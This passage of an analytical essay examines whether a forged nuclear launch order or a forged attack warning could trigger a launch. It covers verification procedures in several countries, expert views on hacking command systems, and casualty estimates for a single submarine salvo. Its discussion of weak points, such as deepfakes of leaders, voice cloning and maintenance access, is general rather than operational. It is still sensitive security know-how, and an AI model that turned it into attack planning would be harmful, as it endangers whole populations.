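Fritz also describes how an order would have reached a submarine carrying Polaris, the missile Britain used before Trident. A closed-circuit television link let the officer in charge at naval headquarters see the Prime Minister in Downing Street. If the link failed, Downing Street could send a code. Seeing the Prime Minister on screen was good evidence at the time that an order was genuine, but deepfakes would make it much weaker today. These details come from declassified papers on a retired system, so the present arrangements may be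 quite different.

A forger could try instead to convince a British captain that the government no longer existed. The captain would make several checks before opening the Prime Minister's letter, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 was still on the air. Even a fully deceived captain might not fire. The letter may order retaliation, leave the choice to the captain, or place the submarine under Australian or American command, and only the Prime Minister is supposed to know which.

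*Can nuclear weapons be hacked?* (Dunn, 2018) reports Futter's account that several British officials thought nobody could hack a Trident submarine because it was lying at the bottom of the North Atlantic. Depth does block remote connections, but Futter replied that a submarine depends on many computer systems, from the reactor to the toilets, that somebody has to write all of them, and that the submarine returns to port for updates. Unal and Lewis likewise worry about equipment that technicians plug in during maintenance. This is a good argument that somebody could disable a submarine, but a weaker one that somebody could forge a launch order, since many of those systems are unlikely to hold launch codes.

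Futter's point about the missiles themselves is harder to answer. Britain doesn't write the software for its American-built Trident missiles, and he doubts that anyone in Britain could check all of it. Bad data can send a missile the wrong way. In June 2016 a British submarine off Florida fired an unarmed Trident that was supposed to fly south-east across the Atlantic but reportedly headed for the United States. According to Dunn, the Ministry of Defence said the missile had received the wrong information, detected the error and destroyed itself. Unal told him that a hacked missile would behave this way, but so would one with an ordinary data error. Dunn cites no evidence of a hacker.

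Russian crews depend on codes from higher command. Fritz writes that the General Staff can send unlock and launch codes directly to the commanders of individual weapons, or launch missiles itself from several command centres. He also repeats reports that the plotters of the attempted coup in August 1991 cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off from his nuclear briefcase, and that somebody then deactivated the other two briefcases. If the reports are true, people inside the system responded to doubts about who was in charge by making a launch harder.

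An earlier Soviet crew, aboard the submarine B-59 in October 1962, had more freedom. An American aircraft carrier and 11 destroyers had trapped B-59 near Cuba and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface and identify itself. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war had started and wanted to destroy the carrier with his nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the only one of the three senior officers who opposed firing, eventually persuaded him to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. Anderson tells the story as fact, while Fritz introduces it with the word "allegedly".

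Nobody had sent B-59 a launch order, real or forged. Savitsky drew his own conclusion from explosions that the Americans had meant as a request to surface, so no check on orders could have stopped him. The rule requiring a third officer's consent did stop him, but only because Arkhipov heard the same explosions and judged them for himself. If a crew can fire without a code from outside, a forger has no code to steal, but the crew is more exposed to anything that makes its officers believe a war has started.

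### Orders inserted low in the chain

Fritz made the fullest public case that terrorists might forge a launch order. The president is never at the launch site, so the order has to be transmitted, and he argued that an attacker could in theory falsify it at any of several points along the way. A state that spreads its weapons out so that some survive a first strike also gives attackers more targets. If a command centre proved impenetrable, an isolated submarine might be easier. He thought forging an order could appeal to terrorists because building or stealing a bomb is so difficult.

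The argument fits some countries better than others. In the American system, orders go straight from the command centre to the crews, so a forger has few intermediaries to impersonate. In China, as Fritz described it in 2009, orders passed from the top through the military departments and the missile bases to the units that would fire. This longer chain gives a forger more places to insert a false order, but it also has more commanders who might question it. It would be safer only if each commander checked the codes rather than trusting the superior who sent them.

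An order inserted low in the chain would also reach only the weapons below that point. A forger who convinced the Pentagon's command centre that he was the president would achieve much more, because the centre would then write a real order with real codes and send it to every crew it concerned. Fritz suggested that commercial voice-cloning software could produce false spoken commands, but a voice alone would not be enough, because the president also has to answer a challenge from a card. By Blair's account, the president can issue the order alone. Fritz thought the defence secretary had to issue it jointly, which would give a forger one more person to deceive.

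Some arsenals would have nothing ready to fire. In peacetime, by Fritz's account, India kept the nuclear cores of its weapons in storage under its Atomic Energy Commission. It would put them into warheads and mount the warheads on missiles only as an alert progressed. A forged launch order would have been useless without earlier forged orders to assemble the weapons, and the people involved at each step might have questioned them. This safeguard would not work for the nuclear-missile submarines India was also developing, because a submarine must carry its warheads to sea if it is to fire after its country has been attacked.

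Fritz acknowledged most of the difficulties. He wrote that attacking advanced networks could take years of preparation, that updates might ruin the plan in the meantime, and that an attempt to fake a president's command could be discovered at many steps. He shows that a forged order is conceivable, but not how an attacker would obtain the codes.

Lindsay is much more sceptical that terrorists could attack nuclear command. An attack would need long reconnaissance, specialists in the target country's equipment, rehearsals, and an understanding of how its officers would react when something went wrong. Each attack has to be designed for a particular system, so success against one is little evidence that an attack on another would work. Stuxnet took years, and its target was a fuel plant, which should be easier to attack than a working arsenal. Lindsay concludes that non-state groups are unlikely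 to have much ability to do this, and that the most likely intruders are other nuclear powers. Those governments would mostly want to prevent their enemy from launching its missiles.

AI agents may have reduced the need for some of these specialists since 2019, but not the need for codes.

### Official replies

Official statements about these dangers are general. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy statement, the Nuclear Posture Review, called the American command system "assured and effective" but said that cyber weapons had created potential vulnerabilities. It listed authentication and data integrity among the challenges the Pentagon was addressing. Lindsay notes that five years earlier, the head of Strategic Command told senators he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack on nuclear command and on the weapons themselves.

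Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that an assurance like the review's can describe only a single moment. They find the Defense Science Board more realistic. It said in 2013 that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Their criticism of the word "assured" is fair, but the board was asking whether systems would keep working, and a system that fails under attack might still reject a forged order. Neither side's general statements settle what happened in Maine.

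British officials have said even less in public. Dunn searched six years of Ministry of Defence updates to Parliament on the nuclear deterrent and found no mention of cyber security. Futter's explanation was that if officials asked for money to protect the system, somebody would ask them how secure it was.

### Forging a warning instead

A forged warning would avoid most of these obstacles, because any launch order that followed would be genuine.

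Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer give the clearest ranking. Former officials, military leaders and technical experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative examined four scenarios in 2017: a false warning during a crisis, a failure of communications, tampering with components, and the theft of a weapon with the help of hackers. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say a false warning could "absolutely" happen, and they cite the accidental alarms of 1980 and 1983 as evidence that somebody could cause one deliberately. A forged launch order was not among the four scenarios. They call it "less credible than other scenarios", though they think the risk may grow.

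Others have said similar things. Unal told Dunn that she worried most about a decision-maker acting on misinformation. Futter thought misinformation was most dangerous for the American and Russian land-based missiles that can launch within minutes. Anderson also names false warnings and miscalculation as the main risk. These opinions are less independent than they look, because Futter was a member of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's group and Anderson was summarising its report.

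Fritz reached much the same view, even though he is best known for the forged-order scenario. He thought that creating a false signal inside a warning system would be relatively easy, and that the main difficulty would be getting in, since such systems are probably cut off from outside networks. The deception would need to be believable for only about 15 minutes.

He also suggested that terrorists might provoke a launch without entering a nuclear system, by combining an ordinary attack with false claims of responsibility and forged government statements. He gave real examples of such forgeries. In 2007, during cyberattacks on Estonia, somebody planted a fake letter of apology from the prime minister on his party's website. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, an email falsely claiming responsibility seemed to come from Russia, but investigators later traced it to Pakistan. Neither forgery started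 a war, but India and Pakistan would have very little time to identify one, and Futter told Dunn that even a simple attack that blocked communications could quickly escalate a crisis between them.

Lindsay doesn't share the general ranking. He lists 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation and judges how plausible each is. He rates both an unauthorised launch and a misinterpreted warning as "possible", which means that many other things would also have to go wrong. He gives a lower rating to an outsider deliberately tricking one nuclear state into thinking that another is about to attack. It isn't clear to him what the outsider would gain. He also notes that hundreds or even thousands of false alarms have occurred without a decision to launch.

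Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer disagree with Lindsay. They think a non-state group or some other third party would be the most plausible source of a forged warning, apparently because a government would rarely want to provoke a nuclear attack on itself. Lindsay gives more weight to ability, and doubts that terrorists have enough of it. Both could be right, in which case the people most likely to want a forged warning are among the least able to produce one. All these ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the probabilities.

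Lindsay worries most about a different kind of deception, in which one country secretly disables its rival's nuclear command system. The attacker can't announce this, because the rival would repair the damage. So the rival keeps making threats, believing that its missiles work, while the attacker sees no reason to back down. Given what it knows, each side can reasonably think that it would do well in a war.

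Accidents support the view that a warning is probably easier to fake than an order. Faulty chips, test software and sunlight have all caused warning systems to show attacks that weren't happening. The only reported case of a false launch order that passed a crew's checks is John Bordne's disputed story from Okinawa. But a forged warning would have to match data from satellites and radars that work in different ways, and the leader who received it could still decide to wait. A forged order with valid codes would be harder to stop once it had passed its checks, because it would go to people whose job is to carry it out within minutes.

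More time would help against both. Blair wanted the United States and Russia to take their missiles off high alert and give up plans to launch them on early signs of an attack. A president would then have longer to find out whether a warning was true. Silo crews would have time to check a surprising order with somebody else before firing, as submarine crews reportedly do already.

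## The damage a forged launch order could do

If a forged order led one missile submarine to fire at cities, several million people would probably die within hours. A single missile could kill hundreds of thousands. The attacked country would see a real attack and might retaliate before anyone could prove the order was forged, so the final toll would depend mostly on how its leaders responded. Even a forged order that a crew rejected could make war more likely.

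### One Russian submarine, 1998

The best-known estimate is in *Accidental Nuclear War* (Forrow, Blair and colleagues, 1998), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The team worked out what would happen if one Russian Delta IV submarine fired its missiles at the United States by accident or without authorisation. Most of them were doctors, but they included Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer. They chose a submarine partly because Russia's General Staff could not constantly monitor its crew or electronically override a launch, as it could with missiles on land. They thought a false warning was the most likely cause of an accidental attack, but the damage would be the same if the crew were obeying a forged order.

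The submarine carried 16 missiles, each with four 100-kiloton warheads, 64 in all. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. Forrow and colleagues assumed that Russia had assigned two missiles to each of eight urban areas and that four of the 16 would fail. That left 48 warheads. Eight would hit each of four areas, and four would hit each of the other four.

They then drew a circle with a radius of 4.3 km around each explosion. On a hazy day, with visibility of 8 km, the fireball would deliver at least ten calories of heat to every square centimetre within that distance. Fires would start all over the circle and merge into a firestorm, with hurricane-force winds and air hotter than boiling water, and nearly everyone inside would die. Each circle covers about 58 square km. Without overlap, 48 circles would cover about 2,800 square km, slightly more than Luxembourg, but some overlap, so the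 total area is smaller.

The death toll is therefore roughly the number of people who lived inside the circles, according to the 1990 census. It came to 6,838,000.

| Urban area | Warheads | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 | 3,193,000 |
| San Francisco Bay area | 8 | 739,000 |
| Washington, D.C. | 8 | 728,000 |
| Boston | 4 | 609,000 |
| Atlanta | 8 | 428,000 |
| Chicago | 4 | 425,000 |
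| Pittsburgh | 4 | 375,000 |
| Seattle | 4 | 341,000 |

New York accounts for nearly half the deaths. Atlanta has fewer deaths than Boston, even though twice as many warheads hit it, because fewer people lived in its circles. The total therefore depends a good deal on which missiles fail.

### How far to trust the figure

Physicians for Social Responsibility, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, helped pay for the study, and the article argues for taking missiles off high alert. Its authors had a reason to want an alarming number, but they stated their main assumptions, so readers can see how changing one affects the result.

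The death toll depends most on the assumed firestorm. Whether separate fires merge depends on the weather and on how much there is to burn, and a circle that covers water, runways or scattered suburbs might not burn as the study assumes. The toll is also sensitive to the fire's radius, because the burned area grows with the square of the radius. If nearly everyone died within 3 km instead of 4.3, the burned area would shrink by about half and, assuming people were spread evenly, the toll would fall to about 3.3 million.

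The choice of targets matters nearly as much, because a salvo aimed at remote bases would kill far fewer people at first than one aimed at cities. Forrow and colleagues wrote that Russia's submarine missiles were believed to be aimed at "soft" targets, usually in or near cities, while its more accurate silo missiles would attack military installations. They called their assignment of missiles to targets plausible, but nobody outside Russia could check it.

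In 1994 the United States and Russia said they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. According to Forrow and colleagues, this added "not even one second" to the time needed to launch, because crews supply the targets as part of the normal procedure. By default, American land-based missiles would fall in the ocean, while Russian missiles would return to military targets programmed earlier. The ocean setting is useful protection against a technical accident but much less useful against a forged order, because a launch order also selects the targets.

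Other choices in the study make the figure too low. The circles would be larger on a clear day, and the method leaves out people outside them who would be killed by blast or burns. The census counts people where they sleep, but many of these districts hold far more people during working hours. The country's population has also grown by about a third since 1990, though Pittsburgh's has shrunk.

The largest omission is fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind from an explosion near the ground. Forrow and colleagues estimated that one such explosion would contaminate a strip 30 to 60 km long and 3 to 5 km wide, where people without shelter would receive a lethal dose within six hours. Treated as a rectangle, the strip covers 90 to 300 square km, up to five times the area of the fire. They thought later deaths, mainly from fallout, could plausibly outnumber the immediate ones. They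 gave no total because it would depend on the wind and how many people found shelter or escaped.

Hospitals could do little for the injured. The whole country had 1,708 beds in burn units, most of them already occupied, and most of the big medical centres in these urban areas were inside the zones of total destruction. Outside medical help was slow to arrive even after the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, which killed 6,500 people but released no radiation.

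Several million immediate deaths is a reasonable estimate for an attack on cities, but the exact figure of 6,838,000 is much less certain than it looks.

### Submarine loads in 2026

The 1998 scenario still matches submarines in Russia's fleet. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 Russian missile submarines, five of them Delta IVs. Each submarine still carries 16 missiles. The paper's table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, still lists four 100-kiloton warheads for each Delta IV missile.

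Forrow and colleagues expected the Delta IV to remain the mainstay of the Russian fleet, but the newer Borei class, with eight boats, now outnumbers it. Each of a Borei's missiles can carry six 100-kiloton warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues think Russia loads only four to stay within the limits of New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range weapons. At four per missile, a Borei carries 64 warheads, as many as the submarine in the study. Fully loaded, it would carry 96, and 72 would arrive if a quarter of the missiles failed.

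New START expired in February 2026. Russia says it will keep to the limits for now, and adding warheads to all its submarines could take months. The treaty's end also stopped the official exchange of data, which Russia had suspended in 2023, so outside estimates will become less reliable. These estimates already differ. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's submarines carry about 704 warheads, while the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Current status* gives 544. The lower figure is about 42 per submarine, a third fewer than in the 1998 scenario.

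In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that an American ballistic missile submarine carries an average of about 90 warheads on up to 20 missiles. The warheads have yields of 8, 90 or 455 kilotons. The United States has 14 of these submarines. Eight to ten are usually at sea, and four or five of those are ready to fire at short notice. If a forged order reached only the submarines on highest alert and all of them obeyed it, they could fire about 360 to 450 warheads.

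A forger who deceived a national command centre could also trigger land-based missile launches. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that countries keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Forged orders could quickly launch at most that many, and only if they deceived both countries at once.

### A single missile

A successful forged order would launch at least one missile. In the 1998 study's scenario, Boston, Chicago, Pittsburgh and Seattle are each hit by four warheads, the number carried by one missile on a Russian Delta IV submarine. The estimated deaths range from 341,000 to 609,000 per city, so this is a rough estimate of the toll from a single Russian submarine missile aimed at a large city.

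The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* states that all 400 deployed American silo missiles now carry one warhead each, though about half could be refitted to carry three. One warhead can still kill a very large number of people in a crowded place. The eight warheads in the New York scenario killed an average of about 400,000 people each, more than the four in the Seattle scenario killed in total.

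### Why nobody can call a missile back

A bomber crew can turn round if its headquarters discovers a mistake, but a ballistic missile can't because its engines burn for only a few minutes. After that, the warheads coast through space for most of the half-hour flight to another continent.

Missiles on test flights carry a radio receiver and an explosive charge that can destroy them on command. As far as is publicly known, armed missiles do not, because an enemy who obtained the destruct code could destroy all of a country's retaliatory missiles in flight. The receiver would also give hackers one more thing to attack. But without this equipment, a government that discovers the forgery a minute after launch can only warn the target.

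Missile defence is not dependable either. Forrow and colleagues called it unproven and doubted that it could ever protect fully. The United States has since built a small system to stop attacks by a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. It might stop a single warhead, but it would have little chance against 48.

### Whether the attacked country would retaliate

Officers exposed past false warnings by finding that other sensors showed nothing. If a forged order caused a launch, satellites and radars would both detect real missiles. The attacked country's leaders would then have to judge whether the enemy government had intended the launch, which they could not determine from sensor data.

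Russia's published policy permits retaliation but doesn't require it. According to Kristensen and colleagues' summary, the 2024 version still lists reliable data on a missile attack among its conditions for using nuclear weapons. Missiles that an American crew fired on a forged order would meet this condition. Outsiders don't know whether Russia's war plans changed with the text. Kristensen and colleagues also report that the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff must countersign a launch order from the president. If so, at least one other person would have a chance to argue for waiting.

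The attacked country would have a strong military reason to wait before retaliating. Forty-eight warheads on American cities would not damage the US submarines at sea, which carry roughly 700 to 900 warheads. A president could spend a day finding out what had happened and still be able to retaliate. Russia could also wait, as long as enough of its own submarines and mobile missiles were hidden. But a leader watching the first missiles would not know whether more were coming. After millions of deaths, the public might also demand revenge, whoever had issued the order.

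Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a mathematical model of how leaders might launch by mistake. For each kind of alarm, they multiply the number expected in a year by the chance that an alarm becomes serious enough for a leader to have to decide whether to launch, and then by the chance that the leader does so. Adding up the results gives a yearly rate, *x*, and the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*).

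One kind of alarm in the model is a nuclear attack by terrorists that looks like an attack by the other country. This includes terrorists getting past a country's safeguards and launching its missiles. The model's median estimate is that terrorism of all kinds would force leaders to decide how to respond about 0.0006 times a year, or once in 1,700 years, compared with once in a century for ordinary false alarms.

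This comparison is only weak evidence that a forged order is a small part of the danger. The terrorism figure starts from a survey of experts about nuclear attacks in general, and Barrett and colleagues think the survey's answers were too high. They also assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, which a forger who wanted a war would have good reason to do.

A preprint of the paper estimates the chance of a mistaken American or Russian launch from all causes together at a median of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

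That last figure can be used to check the model. Barrett and colleagues assume that a US-Russian crisis occurs about once every 37 years on average. For crises alone to produce a 1% yearly risk, roughly one in three would have to end in a mistaken launch. That share seems high, but the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without one, is a single case and can't rule it out. The decades without a mistaken launch don't settle the matter either, because even at a 2% yearly risk there is almost a 50% chance of going 37 years without one.

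The model is more useful for showing which changes would help. In its calculations, the median risk would fall by two-thirds if both countries credibly kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. The extra time would also help after a forged launch, if the launching country used it to call the other country.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

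In the incident Heeley described, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. The missile had no explosive warhead and came down near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, did not fire back.

Pakistan's restraint is evidence that a government can absorb an unexplained missile from an enemy without retaliating. Forrow and colleagues mention at least five earlier occasions when American missiles able to carry nuclear weapons flew over other countries or crashed in or near them, and none started a war.

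All of these incidents were much easier to forgive than a forged nuclear launch would be. The BrahMos was a single missile that crashed without exploding, and the two countries were not in a crisis, so Pakistan could wait without losing anyone. Its leaders did not have to show restraint after the destruction of a city, as they might after a forged nuclear launch.

India's two days of public silence were less encouraging, because after a nuclear launch a government would have half an hour at most to admit the mistake and persuade its enemy that it was one. Its own officials would still be finding out what had happened, and some might suspect that the enemy had forged the order.

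### A wider war

Forrow and colleagues mention only briefly the worst outcome, that retaliation could lead to an all-out exchange. They cite a World Health Organization estimate of billions of direct and indirect casualties worldwide from such an exchange, made in 1987 when arsenals were several times larger. Kristensen and Korda count about 9,745 warheads available for use today, of which about 4,000 are deployed with missiles and aircraft. A war with those weapons could still kill far more people than the submarine attack that started it.

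Barrett and colleagues write that a war using much of the American and Russian arsenals could severely reduce food production for years, and might cause modern civilisation to collapse or even humanity to die out. They take these possibilities from other research and do not test them in their model.

Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth for years if enough of it rose above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. Scientists disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how much would rise that high, partly because they disagree about whether cities would burn in firestorms. That assumption also largely determines the death toll in the 1998 study. Without firestorms, there would be fewer immediate deaths and less cooling. A large famine is therefore a serious possibility after a major nuclear war, but extinction is much more speculative.

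### Forged orders that fail

A forged order that a crew rejects kills nobody directly, but the crew would report it, and commanders would have to assume that somebody had gained access to a channel they trusted. They might put their forces on higher alert while they investigated. The other side could see the preparations without knowing the reason and raise its own alert.

Higher alert also makes the next mistake more dangerous, because in a crisis one faulty sensor could be enough to convince leaders that they are under attack. A failed forgery could therefore make a later, unrelated false alarm more believable.

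The break-in itself might count as an attack. Russia's 2024 policy also allows nuclear use after enemy action against critically important state or military infrastructure, if disabling it would disrupt a nuclear response. An intruder who damaged a command network while trying to send a false order could meet this condition without launching anything. As with missiles, Russia would not have to respond with nuclear weapons, but its leaders could say that their published policy allowed it.

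A failed forgery would also make crews slower to believe genuine orders. In 1971, American regulators suspended the code words for emergency broadcasts within a week of one false message. A nuclear force could not do without its codes, but it could replace them, which can take a day at a missile base and weeks for submarines. It could also demand a second confirmation, as the US Navy reportedly did after it discovered the flaw in Maine. Either change would make another forgery harder, but could also delay a real order or stop it from arriving in time. An enemy might therefore send a forged order to weaken a country's deterrent, without expecting the order to work.

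Investigators might also blame the wrong country. The teenagers who broke into India's nuclear laboratory in 1998 went through American military computers, but nobody had to decide within minutes whether the United States was responsible. If the Pentagon found a forged launch order during a confrontation with Russia, many officials would suspect Russia first. A terrorist group or a third country could exploit that suspicion, and investigators might need weeks to examine the computers involved and clear Russia.
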